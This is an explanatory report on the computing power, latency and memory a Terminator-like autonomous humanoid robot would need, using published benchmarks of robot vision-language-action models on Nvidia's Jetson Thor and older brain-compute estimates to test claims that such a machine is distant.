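# The Hardware and Memory a Terminator-Style Robot Would Need, and Why Analysts Consider It Distant

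## The machine in question and the argument that it is distant

The Terminator is a humanoid killing machine from a series of American science fiction films that began with James Cameron's *The Terminator* in 1984. Arnold Schwarzenegger played it in most of them. People who write about robots and artificial intelligence (AI) use it as shorthand for a robot that acts on its own among people, and many add that no such robot is close. Some base this on hardware, arguing that a machine like the film's would need advanced robotics and very large computing power and memory, so it is much further off than the changes in chip design now under way.

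### What the films specify

Schwarzenegger's character is a model called the T-800, a metal skeleton under living human skin. Skynet, an AI at war with humanity, sends it from 2029 back to 1984 to kill a woman named Sarah Connor. The following list is roughly what an engineer would have to reproduce from the first two films, leaving out the time travel and the skin.

| Requirement | In the films | What an engineer would measure |
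|---|---|---|
| Act in real time | It chases and fights people who are themselves moving | Latency, the delay between an observation and the action based on it |
| Handle unfamiliar tasks and places | It arrives in Los Angeles with only its target's name and city | How many new tasks it manages without fresh training |
| Converse | It passes for a person and copies other people's voices | Time to answer, and mistakes made |
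| Learn | It picks up swearing and slang from people it meets | Memory that the machine can rewrite as it works |
| Work without a network link | Nobody has built Skynet yet in 1984 | Computing and memory inside the body |
| Withstand damage | Gunfire harms only the skin; a fuel tanker explosion slows one leg | Faults and lost parts it can survive |
| Run for years | 120 years on its power cell, by its own account in the second film | Stored energy, and hours between breakdowns |

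Much of the argument depends on the T-800 having no network link. There is no Skynet to consult in 1984, so the robot has to perceive, decide and remember using only the chips inside its own body, which engineers call onboard computing. Larry Yaeger, a computer scientist then at Apple who checked the script of *Terminator 2* for technical sense, describes those chips in an essay on the website Shinyverse. He pictured blocks of many small processors working in parallel, with wide data channels between the blocks, stacked in three dimensions into something like a thick chocolate bar. In the film, the computer is small enough to hold in one hand, and the power cell, which can hardly be an ordinary battery, runs it for over a century.

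The list omits consciousness and malice. Skynet is self-aware in the films, and Yaeger discusses how a learning computer might become self-aware, but the hardware argument requires only a machine that behaves as the table describes.

### Machines that are not this machine

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and physically affect the world. This definition covers machines from surgical instruments to self-driving cars, including many that use no AI. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with legs or a wheeled base, two arms, and hands or grippers. Most of the confusion about how close the Terminator is comes from machines that meet some of the requirements in the table but not others.

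Factory robots have met the real-time requirement for decades. Engineers write out the rules and mathematics for every movement, and the arm repeats the movements. In *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) regard such specialist machines as largely a solved problem. They also note that a specialist does one task at one station and stands idle when the work moves elsewhere. It has no instructions for an unfamiliar room.

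A teleoperated robot, which a person controls from a distance, can look far more like the one in the film. In October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) says it is pretty clear that human operators were steering them. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* describes a video in which a bartending Optimus reached up as if to take off a pair of headphones and then fell over, presumably because its operator had just removed a headset. Such a demonstration is decent evidence about motors and joints but no evidence about autonomy, the ability to choose and carry out actions without a person steering.

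Electronic jamming in war zones cuts the radio link between a military drone and its operator. Stanford University describes two remedies: a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone, or onboard AI that lets it navigate or recognise a target alone. A drone with onboard AI can work without a network link, but it has one narrow job and cannot open a door or hold a conversation. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, made the same distinction, telling Intagliata in *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* that the weapons that worry him are "much simpler technologies" than the Terminator.

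Software agents are AI models that carry out many-step tasks on a computer. They easily meet the conversation requirement and can handle a wide range of unfamiliar work, but they have no body and don't need to answer quickly to be useful. The line between software agents and robots is less clear than it was. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when given a robotic arm and video from the robot's point of view.

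Skynet is the last of these, and people often confuse it with the Terminator. In the films it begins as a military computer network, and by the third film it is software spread across thousands of servers. It has no weight limit and no battery. It could fill any number of buildings with computers and act through whatever machines it controlled. The difficulty of fitting a computer into a walking body, discussed below, therefore applies to the T-800 but not to Skynet.

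### The units

Describing the robot's hardware in numbers requires a few units of measurement. Jetson Thor, a computer that the chipmaker Nvidia sells for use inside humanoid robots, illustrates most of them.

Parameters are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts to improve the model's output, and their count measures the model's size. Chiam and colleagues put most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters. At one byte each, 14 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes.

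FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second. NVIDIA rates Jetson Thor at up to 2,070 teraflops, or about two thousand trillion operations per second. A person doing one sum a second would need about 65 million years to do as many operations as Jetson Thor can do in one second at that rate. The rating is for a number format called FP4, which uses four bits per number and can therefore represent at most 16 values. Coarser formats yield higher figures, so a FLOPS figure is of little use without its format.

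Memory capacity is how many bytes a computer can hold ready for use. Thor has 128 gigabytes. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second can move between the memory and the processor. A large memory with low bandwidth is slow to read, just as a large room with a narrow doorway is slow to empty. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Makes First Major Move in Physical AI With Jetson Thor* lists Thor's bandwidth as 273 gigabytes per second, so the processor needs nearly half a second to read everything in a full memory once.

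Two kinds of memory matter here, DRAM and flash storage. DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents without power. Robots use a low-power kind called LPDDR, and data centres use a stacked, high-speed kind called HBM. Flash storage is slower and cheaper, and it keeps its contents without power. Thor has 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, and Wccftech also lists a one-terabyte flash drive, which has about eight times the capacity.

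Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, and watt-hours measure how much energy it has used or stored. Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a humanoid's battery holds about 2,000 watt-hours, enough to run a two-kilowatt room heater for an hour. That battery could run Thor at full power for about 15 hours, but this would leave no energy for moving the robot.

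### The argument

Because no single writer makes the whole argument, the version below is reconstructed from the claims of several people, some of whom would not accept its conclusion.

1. The machine must act within real-time deadlines.
2. Doing so takes very large computing power.
3. It also takes very large memory.
4. The body can neither carry and power a computer of that size nor depend on a remote one.
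5. Bodies and physical skills also fall short of what the machine would need.

Analysts consider the machine distant, but they expect changes soon in chip architecture, which is the way a chip arranges its processors, its memory and the connections between them.

Chiam and colleagues come closest to holding the first four premises, though they write about robots for factories and homes. On premise 1, they observe that a chatbot can be slow without its output getting worse, whereas a slow robot's surroundings change before it acts, making its planned action obsolete. Robots work in a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and moving, and each cycle has a deadline. Premise 2 comes from their account of generality. A narrow robot needs little planning and can run a small model, but a robot for open-ended tasks needs a large model that can reason about what it sees, and large models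 need a lot of computation. The film machine's ability to cope with unfamiliar places therefore increases the computation it needs, and premise 2 would be much weaker without that requirement.

The boldest claim for premise 3 is Elon Musk's October 2026 prediction that humanoid robots' demand for memory would eventually exceed every other use on Earth, reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'*. But the argument depends on how much memory one machine needs, and Musk's prediction is about all robots combined. A billion robots with modest memories would fulfill it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Humanoid robots eyed as next driver of memory chip demand* (2026) comes closer, with projections of hundreds of gigabytes of memory and storage in each sophisticated humanoid.

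Chiam and colleagues support only the first half of premise 4, that a single data-centre processor would use more power than the rest of the robot and drain its battery. They propose offloading, which means sending part of the robot's computing to machines elsewhere over a network, and they expect the biggest developers to do this. They concede that offloading fails where the connection is poor. The unqualified claim in the second half, that the robot "cannot depend on a remote one", also relies on the film, in which the T-800 has no network to use.

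Premise 5 has the most support among people who build robots. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), one roboticist answered "Not reliably" when asked about stairs and doors, and another did not think the problem was totally solved. According to Stanford University, there are major technical obstacles to letting humanoids loose among the general public, because they would need to be safer and have more dexterity (skilled handling of varied objects) than they do now. Jonathan Roberts, of Queensland University of Technology's Centre for Robotics, says ultra-reliable hardware is extremely difficult to engineer, which is relevant because the film machine runs for decades.

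The first four premises form a chain about computing, and if any one of them fails, so does that half of the case. For instance, if the necessary computer turned out to be small, nobody would need to ask whether a robot could carry it. Premise 5 is independent of them and could make the machine distant even if computing posed no obstacle. The part of the conclusion about chips needs its own evidence, since the difficulty of building a robot does not make a new chip arrive any sooner.

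### What "distant" has to mean

The conclusion that the robot is "distant" is too vague to be proved wrong. It should specify a capability and the date it is expected, because the published estimates differ widely and are mostly about different machines.

Robohub's *Killer robots will be nothing like the movies show* puts the film robots "many decades, if not centuries" away, but that estimate is for sentient humanoids with evil intent, and the specification above does not include sentience. After interviewing the Caltech roboticist Aaron Ames in about 2020, Nerdist guessed that engineers might build something like the T-800's skeleton within a few decades. The guess covered only the body, and Ames himself gave no date. Understanding AI expects it to take many years, maybe decades, for humanoids to get past the obstacles to ordinary physical work. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics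 lab Pantograph, argues in the Hindustan Times article that a robot able to assemble its own siblings is less than two years off. Gajewski's forecast is the most useful of the four here, whether or not it comes true, because it gives a specific task and a deadline that anyone can check.

A list of specific tasks can define what the robot must be able to do, as with the 15 household feats for robots that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in September 2025. Understanding AI describes the list, which includes three feats that involve opening doors and one that involves peeling an orange. Any such list also needs a success rate, because, as Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* warns, a demonstration video may show the one attempt in a hundred that worked.

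A testable version of the conclusion might be that, before 2040, no humanoid robot with all its computing on board will be able, nine times out of ten, to enter a house it has never seen, climb the stairs, find a named person, talk with them and do an hour-long job they request, with no operator or radio link. The year and success rate are only illustrative. This version leaves out the gunfire and the 120-year endurance. Including them would make the conclusion much more likely to hold but much less interesting, because a machine could fail on endurance alone and still do nearly everything that makes the film robot alarming.

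Forecasters who call a change in chip architecture "near" have to specify which change they mean, just as they have to specify the task when they make forecasts about robots. LPDDR6, a new generation of low-power memory, is easy to call near because Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the memory maker Micron has already begun sending samples to customers, but it is less clearly a change in architecture.

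## How much computing real-time action takes

The first two premises are that the machine must act within real-time deadlines and that doing so takes very large computing power. The first is true of any robot that moves among people, though some parts of its control system have much tighter deadlines than others. The second is less certain, because a computer smaller than a shoebox can already run useful robot models. It is still unclear how much more computation a robot would need to handle unfamiliar tasks and places.

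### One pass through the control loop

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, makes a good worked example because the sizes of its parts are public. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated how fast various computers could run it on a robot with two arms and three cameras. One pass goes like this:

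1. Each camera supplies an image of 224 by 224 pixels.
2. A vision encoder, which is a network of 400 million parameters, converts each image into 256 tokens. A token is the unit in which these models take in material, such as a patch of an image or a piece of a word.
3. A language model of 2 billion parameters reads the 768 image tokens along with about 32 tokens of instruction, 800 in all.
4. An action generator of 300 million parameters starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a list of 50 future actions. Each action consists of 14 numbers that tell the two arms how to move.
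5. The motors carry out the actions in order, the cameras supply new images, and the next pass begins.

On Jetson Thor, the vision encoder would take about 6 milliseconds, the language model 20 and the action generator 26, for a total of 53 milliseconds, or 19 passes a second. These calculated times assume ideal software. When Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a carefully tuned version of π0 on a desktop graphics card, the real program ran at 73 to 83% of the calculated speed.

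### Slow plans and fast corrections

Nineteen passes a second is enough for folding a shirt but not for staying upright, because a robot that has started to trip needs a correction within a few hundredths of a second. Many robots therefore divide the work between two layers. Chiam and colleagues describe a planning layer that views the scene and decides what to do a few times a second, and an action layer that turns the current plan into motor commands hundreds of times a second. NVIDIA divides a humanoid's software into more parts but also allows more time for reasoning about a task than for controlling the joints.

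This works because plans and sensor readings go out of date at different rates. A plan to fetch a cup from the kitchen may stay sensible for a minute, while a reading of the ankle's angle is useless almost immediately. The action layer can keep following the last plan while the planning layer works on the next one, so a slow planner does not make the robot fall over, though it may delay the robot in detecting that someone has moved the cup.

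Running π0's language model less often than its other parts gives only a modest gain on Thor. Jiang and colleagues calculated that limiting the language model to five updates a second would let the robot produce new actions about 28 times a second instead of 19. The gain is modest because the vision encoder and action generator would still have to run every time, which takes 32 milliseconds in total.

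Engineers can also compensate for a slow model by having it produce a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, in each pass. The robot carries out one chunk while the computer works on the next, so it doesn't have to stop between passes. If a chunk contains 48 actions and the robot performs 30 a second, the computer has 1.6 seconds to produce the next chunk.

A chunk hides the pause, but the robot's information is no fresher. If a person steps in the way just after the cameras capture their images, the robot can't respond until a later pass finishes. Jiang and colleagues note that playing out more of each chunk before replacing it makes the motion smoother but the robot slower to react.

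### What delay costs

In 100 milliseconds, a robot running at 7 metres a second covers 70 centimetres, and one walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 centimetres. People usually take 200 milliseconds or more to respond to something they see, so a machine chasing them would not need perfect reflexes, but it could not take a second to compute each turn.

The best evidence on how delay affects a robot's work comes from *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2027), which tested four models on three computers. Each model attempted 40 simulated robot-arm tasks 30 times on each computer under each of three timing settings, for a total of 43,200 attempts. The simulated world kept moving while the model worked. *Beyond LLM Serving* puts the usual deadline for delicate handling at about 33 milliseconds per action, and none of the models could complete a pass that quickly, even on a desktop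 graphics card.

The timing settings controlled how early the computer began its next pass. For a chunk of 16 actions, it began when two, four or eight actions remained. Jung and colleagues then set the robot's pace so that the remaining actions would last one and a half times as long as the computer's slowest response. Starting with eight actions left instead of two therefore let the robot move faster. However, the robot then performed eight actions between capturing an image and starting to act on it, although the delay in milliseconds was the same. A given delay also matters more to a running robot than to one standing at a table, because the running robot does more during the delay.

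Every combination of model and computer succeeded less often as the robot sped up. In the worst case, the success rate fell by 56 percentage points between the latest start and the earliest. On the desktop card, two models lost 15 to 20 points and the other two lost 31 to 49. π0.5, a successor to π0, declined the least.

On Thor, π0.5 succeeded in 95.7% of the longer tasks with the latest start, but it performed one action every 271 milliseconds, far slower than the 33-millisecond deadline. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 was the only one of the four models that could beat that deadline on Thor. It did so only with the earliest start, and it was one of the two models whose success rates fell most. A robot with today's onboard computer therefore has trouble doing these tasks both quickly and reliably.

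This evidence supports premise 1 well, but it comes from a simulator and from robot arms at tables. A legged robot in a crowd would face disturbances that the simulator leaves out. The large differences between models also suggest that better design could remove some of the penalty without a faster chip.

### Counting the operations

Premise 2 needs a number. A simple formula gives a decent estimate of the arithmetic in one pass of a language model:

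operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the computer uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token. It leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with each other, which is small when the input is short.

π0's language model has 2 billion parameters and processes 800 tokens, so one pass takes 2 × 2 billion × 800 = 3.2 trillion operations. Ten passes a second take 32 trillion operations per second. By the same formula, the vision encoder adds about 0.6 trillion operations per pass, and the ten steps of the action generator add about 0.3 trillion. The language model accounts for more than three quarters of the arithmetic.

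Actual counts agree well with the formula. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, counted the operations in π0.5, whose language model is also in the 2-billion-parameter class. The language model needed 2.2 trillion operations for an input of 574 tokens and 2.9 trillion for 712 tokens. The formula predicts 2.3 and 2.8 trillion.

Whether 32 trillion operations a second is a lot for Thor depends on which of its peak speeds one uses. NVIDIA quotes 2,070 trillion, which is a "sparse" figure for four-bit numbers. It applies only to models that engineers have pruned so that half of the parameters are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. The table below gives dense figures, which don't depend on pruning.

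| Number format on Thor | Peak, trillion operations a second | Share that π0's language model needs at ten passes a second |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 (four bits), sparse | 2,070 | 1.5% |
| FP4, dense | 1,035 | 3% |
| FP8 (eight bits), dense | 517 | 6% |
| FP16 (sixteen bits), dense | 258 | 12% |

Research papers disagree on the last row. Jiang and colleagues assume 400 trillion operations a second, while Xu and colleagues give 258 trillion. NVIDIA's specification supports the lower figure, because it lists 517 trillion for sparse FP16 and Thor's dense speeds are half its sparse ones. The discrepancy hardly affects the estimate of 19 passes a second. Even at the lower speed, the language model's arithmetic would take only 12 milliseconds, and Jiang and colleagues already allow 20 because Thor's memory cannot deliver the parameters any faster.

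With its other two parts included, π0 needs about 41 trillion operations a second at ten passes. That is about a sixth of even the lowest peak in the table, so premise 2 fails for a robot with π0's abilities. Chip designers seem to recognize that peak speed is not the main problem. According to DIGITIMES's *Humanoid robots expose the limits of chasing higher TOPS* (2026), the industry is paying less attention to trillions of operations per second and more to how well perception, decisions and control work together within limits on power, cost and delay.

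The formula also shows why the fast layer needs little computing power. A network of 10 million parameters that processed one token's worth of joint readings 500 times a second would need 10 billion operations a second, about a 3,000th of the figure for π0's language model. The computations with the tightest deadlines are therefore among the smallest, so a robot does not need a huge computer just to keep its balance.

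The planner could need a very large amount of computing. A planner with 100 billion parameters that read 800 tokens twice a second would need 320 trillion operations a second. That is more than Thor's dense FP16 peak and well over half of its FP8 peak, and no real program reaches peak speed. A planner with a trillion parameters would need 1,600 trillion operations each time it looked at the scene, which would take Thor at least a second and a half even with four-bit numbers. Chiam and colleagues note that the leading language models already have trillions of parameters. If the film machine needed one of those in its head, premise 2 would be right.

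Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic considerably. In NVIDIA's own tests on Thor, a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind, Qwen3-30B-A3B, generated 226 tokens a second, while the conventional Qwen3-32B generated 79.

### Why model size is a poor guide to speed

The operations estimate works for one pass through a known model, but it doesn't establish that a bigger model is always slower. Xu and colleagues tested this by timing 18 publicly available robot models on Thor and on a computer from the chipmaker AMD. One model has two ways of producing actions, so they had 19 cases on each machine. Every case used the same camera images and instruction.

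One pass on Thor took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained 9% of the variance in latency on Thor and 15% on the AMD machine, with both quantities measured on a logarithmic scale, as is usual when values spread this widely. A model's size is therefore a poor predictor of how long a robot will have to wait for it.

The number of times the model had to repeat its work to produce an action mattered much more. GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion parameters and VLA-0 has 3.8 billion, yet VLA-0 was 53 times slower. VLA-0 writes its actions as 208 tokens, one after another, and each token requires another run through the language model. GR00T N1.7 refines a whole chunk of actions together in a few steps.

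Models that write out their reasoning before they act were slow for the same reason. DeepThinkVLA took 2.4 seconds per pass on Thor, but only 142 milliseconds with its reasoning switched off. MolmoAct2-Think took 4.5 seconds, during which a robot running at 7 metres a second would cover about 31 metres. Such delays are a problem for a robot that has to work out what to do in an unfamiliar building. It could reason in the slow layer while the fast layer keeps it moving, but it would still have to avoid collisions.

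Software also made a large difference. Xu and colleagues cut π0.5's time on Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds by using a program written for the chip and storing most of the parameters in fewer bits, which changed the robot's actions slightly. GR00T N1.7 went from 119 to 46 milliseconds. Preparing the images and text on the ordinary processor then took 39% of the time, more than any other step. A third of this was spent waking idle processor cores, which a faster AI chip would not have sped up.

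The 18 models range only from about half a billion to 8 billion parameters, and their designs differ greatly, so the finding doesn't show that size has no effect on speed. When the design stays the same, size affects speed a lot. Jiang and colleagues calculated that enlarging π0 from 2.7 to 9.1 billion parameters would cut its speed on Thor from 19 passes a second to 3.9, and that 16.7 billion would cut it to 2.1. Together, the two studies suggest that a designer can often make a robot model faster without shrinking it, but can't enlarge it indefinitely and expect it to run fast enough for real-time action.

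### Predicting video or leaving out the language model

Two recent systems provide evidence for opposite sides of premise 2. DreamZero is a world action model (WAM), which predicts video of what will happen next and derives the robot's action from it. Ye, Ge and colleagues built it at NVIDIA from a pretrained 14-billion-parameter video-generation model, as described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). They reasoned that a VLA learns from still images and text what a shoelace is, but not how it moves when someone pulls it. A model trained to predict video learns some of how things move.

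DreamZero needs a great deal of computation because it starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a short video and a matching list of actions. A straightforward version took 16 steps and 5.7 seconds to produce each chunk of video and actions on one data-centre processor. The robot performs a chunk in 1.6 seconds, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

Ye and colleagues brought this down to about 150 milliseconds, or 7 passes a second. They split the work between two NVIDIA GB200 processors, reused results that barely changed from one step to the next, and switched most of the arithmetic to four-bit numbers. They also retrained the model to produce usable actions while its video was still mostly noise, so it needed only a single step. Together, these changes made the model 38 times as fast without reducing its 14 billion parameters.

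DreamZero still needs far more computing power than a robot can carry. Chiam and colleagues estimate that its two processors have about twenty times the computing power of one Thor, and they expect DreamZero to manage well under one pass a second on Thor. Simple scaling gives about three seconds per pass. Thor would need to be roughly twice as fast to finish each chunk before the previous one ran out, and twenty times as fast to match the published speed.

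In return, DreamZero handles unfamiliar tasks better than VLAs. Ye and colleagues gave a two-armed robot ten tasks absent from its training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, in unfamiliar places. DreamZero completed 39.5% of the steps on average, against 16.3% for the best VLA they tested. On a different robot arm, it fully completed 22.5% of its unfamiliar tasks, while two VLAs completed 12.5% and 7.5%. Ye and colleagues also found that larger video models produced better predictions and actions. These results support the idea that generality takes more computing. But even with two data-centre processors, a robot that fails more than three quarters of its unfamiliar tasks is not close to the film machine.

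Predicting video takes a lot of computing even in a small model. In tests by Jung and colleagues, the slowest responses from Cosmos-Policy, which has only 2 billion parameters, averaged about a second on Thor, against 0.18 seconds for the larger π0.5. But a WAM may not have to generate the whole video each time. Xu and colleagues timed FastWAM, a related 6-billion-parameter model that runs its video network over the current image only, at 523 milliseconds on Thor before any optimization. It produces 32 actions per pass, so it can keep a robot arm supplied with actions.

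*TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the evidence against premise 2. The researchers asked whether a robot needs a large language model when someone has already told it exactly what to do. They replaced the language model with a small text encoder and let the text and image features adjust each other directly. The resulting model has 0.2 billion parameters, uses 0.9 gigabytes of memory and takes 31.2 milliseconds per pass on a desktop graphics card, or 32 passes a second. Further software tuning cut the time per pass to 7.4 milliseconds.

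TurboVLA's speed does not appear to worsen its performance, at least on the usual tests. It succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that Jung and colleagues also used. π0.5, which has 17 times as many parameters and nearly eight times the delay, succeeded in 96.9%. On four tasks with a real arm, including pressing a stapler and stacking bowls, TurboVLA succeeded 87.5% of the time, about as often as π0.5.

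Tests such as LIBERO cover little of the film machine's job. When Xie and colleagues replaced the written instructions with a bare label for each task, leaving the model no words to understand, it still succeeded 96.6% of the time. A robot can therefore do very well on LIBERO by recognising which of 40 practised tasks it is facing. Xie and colleagues say they did not design TurboVLA for open-ended commands such as "clean the room", which require the robot to work out the steps.

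The case for premise 2 therefore depends almost entirely on the need to handle unfamiliar tasks. Practised movements need little computing, and the requirement keeps falling as software improves. Unfamiliar tasks seem to need more, but nobody knows how much, because no robot yet does them reliably on any computer. The 38-fold speed-up within one project is another reason not to treat today's requirement as fixed.

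### Comparisons with the human brain

An older way to estimate how much computing a humanlike machine would need is to work out how much the brain does. These estimates predate current robot models and are mainly of historical interest, but people still use them to argue that humanlike robots are either close or hopelessly far away.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, instructions a second. He started from the retina, which he reckoned detects edges and movements about 10 million times a second. He estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second to match the retina. He then multiplied by 100,000, because the brain is roughly that many times as large as the retina. Moravec expected cheap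 machines to have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimates the computing needed to simulate a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The estimate depends on how much detail that requires. Simulating neurons as simple units that send pulses would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Adding the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches raises this to about 10²², and adding the chemistry inside cells raises it to about 10²⁵. The paper also lists finer levels of detail that would take far more computing.

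Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways of estimating the answer. One multiplies the number of connections between neurons by how often signals cross them and how many operations each signal might represent, giving between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Others scale up from the retina or from artificial vision networks, or use physical limits on how much computing the brain's energy supply allows. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

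Hardware has reached Moravec's figure on schedule. Thor's dense FP16 peak is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* page lists the kit at $5,499. With four-bit numbers, Thor also reaches Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, but the match is loose because a four-bit multiplication is much less work than the operations Moravec and Carlsmith had in mind. Even an exact match would prove little. Roboticists still don't trust humanoids with stairs and doors, and they could buy more chips without knowing what program to run on them. Most of the difficulty is in creating the right software, which Carlsmith's estimate assumes.

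The comparison with the brain also fails to show that a less powerful computer would be inadequate. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are for copying a brain's internal workings, but a robot only has to get the job done. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person with a minute fraction of the brain's computing power because it doesn't imitate how a person multiplies. Walking and handling objects are much harder to program, so programmers may not find a shortcut as good, but the brain's computing power doesn't rule one out. The estimates also run from 10¹³ to 10²⁵, a range too wide to settle how powerful a robot's computer has to be.

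## How much memory such a machine needs

Premise 3 is that the machine needs very large memory. Whether this is true depends on what "memory" means, since writers on robots use the word for capacity, bandwidth, flash storage and the ability to remember past events. How well a robot remembers depends mostly on how its software selects and uses what the robot has seen. The models that control today's robots fit easily into Jetson Thor's 128 gigabytes, but Thor reads them slowly, and robots still have trouble keeping track of what happened in the last two minutes.

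### Fitting the weights and reading them

Engineers also call a model's parameters its weights. Two short formulas give the capacity that the weights need and the time the processor takes to read them:

bytes of weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

shortest time per pass = bytes read ÷ bandwidth

The second formula gives the shortest possible time because it assumes that memory always delivers data at full speed and arithmetic adds no delay. The table applies both formulas to Thor, which reads about 270 gigabytes a second.

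| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Shortest time to read them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 8 | 5 GB | 19 ms |
| 14 billion | 8 | 14 GB | 52 ms |
| 14 billion | 16 | 28 GB | 104 ms |
| 100 billion | 4 | 50 GB | 185 ms |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Does not fit |

Most leading robot models take up less than a quarter of Thor's memory, even at 16 bits. A trillion-parameter planner, the kind the film machine might need, would take up nearly four times Thor's memory.

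For the models that do fit, bandwidth becomes a limit long before capacity does. Jiang and colleagues treat ten passes a second as an acceptable speed for real-time control. At that rate, Thor can read at most 27 gigabytes per pass, so the other 101 gigabytes can only hold data the model doesn't need on every pass. A slower planning layer, running at two passes a second, could use more of the memory. Its limit would be 135 gigabytes, slightly more than Thor has, although it would have to share the bandwidth with the action layer.

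The processor also has to read some parts of a model several times per pass. π0's action generator takes up only 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits, but the processor reads it at each of its ten steps. Reading those 6 gigabytes in total takes at least 22 milliseconds. The language model is nearly seven times as large, at 4 gigabytes, but takes only about 15 milliseconds because the processor reads it once.

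Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory and reading time, but it can make the robot worse at its tasks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* on OpenVLA, an older robot model with 7 billion parameters. Four-bit weights made OpenVLA only 14% faster, and its success rate on simulated tasks fell from 76.5% to 67.7%. The loss varies with the model and the method, and the performance of Xu and colleagues' version of π0.5 changed only slightly.

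### Using part of the weights

Models that use only some of their weights for each token usually divide most of their weights into groups called experts. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses 30 billion parameters per token. At four bits per parameter, the processor reads 15 gigabytes for each token instead of 500, which would take 56 milliseconds at Thor's bandwidth instead of nearly two seconds. But the next token may need different experts, so all 500 gigabytes must stay in memory that the processor can read quickly. The design also reduces reading less when the model processes camera images, because 800 tokens processed together will collectively use most of the experts.

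Moving the idle experts to flash storage would free up DRAM, but flash is too slow. A fast drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so fetching 15 gigabytes would take about two seconds. Zhou, Chen and colleagues note that engineers can run a large robot model on an ordinary PC processor by storing the part that doesn't fit in memory on disk, but the model then completes less than one pass a second.

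*rMuscle* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to read only part of the weights, for robots that repeat the same factory job. The researchers ranked the units in π0.5's action generator by how much each contributed to the output, and the top half accounted for 84% of the total. When the robot repeated a task, 86% of the important units were the same as before, compared with 71% when it switched tasks. Their program looks up which units mattered last time and reads only the weights for those. It also reuses some of the earlier image processing. Together, these made three robot models 1.23 to 1.42 times as fast on Thor, with no loss of success on real robots. But both shortcuts rely on repetition, and a robot would repeat little in a building it has never seen.

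### When the processor waits for memory

Faster memory helps only if the processor is waiting for data, and published studies seem to disagree about whether it is. Jiang and colleagues calculate that all three parts of π0 are memory-bound on Thor, meaning that reading data takes longer than doing the arithmetic. Zhou, Chen and colleagues describe a compute-bound language model, in which the arithmetic takes longer, followed by a memory-bound action generator. Chiam and colleagues say that computing often limits robot models.

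Most of the disagreement disappears once one works out how many operations a model performs for each byte it reads. Dividing the earlier formula for operations (2 × parameters × tokens) by the formula for bytes cancels out the number of parameters:

operations per byte = 16 × tokens ÷ bits per parameter

At 16 bits, the number of operations per byte equals the number of tokens the model processes together. π0's language model therefore performs about 800 operations per byte, and its action generator, which handles each action as a token, performs about 50. A model that writes its answer one token at a time performs about one, which is why writing out actions or reasoning is so slow.

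A computer's balance point is the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A model that performs fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, and one that performs more is compute-bound. Thor can perform about 258 trillion 16-bit operations and read 273 billion bytes a second, so its balance point is about 945 operations per byte. The three studies that made this comparison used slightly different numbers.

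| Study | Language model, operations per byte | Action generator, operations per byte | Thor's balance point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 543 | 54 | 1,481 |
| Zhou, Chen and colleagues | 840 | 64.5 | 945 |
| Zhou, Li and colleagues | 891 | 34 | 926 |

Jiang and colleagues get a lower figure for the language model because they count every use of memory, including intermediate results. Their balance point is higher because they assume Thor does arithmetic faster. Zhou, Li and colleagues analysed only one kind of layer in π0.5, though it accounts for most of the language model's running time.

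In all three studies, the language model falls below Thor's balance point, so in theory it is memory-bound on Thor, though only narrowly in two of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues calculate that one layer needs 228 microseconds of arithmetic and 237 microseconds of reading from memory, and they say the real bottleneck depends on the software and on how fast the hardware runs in practice.

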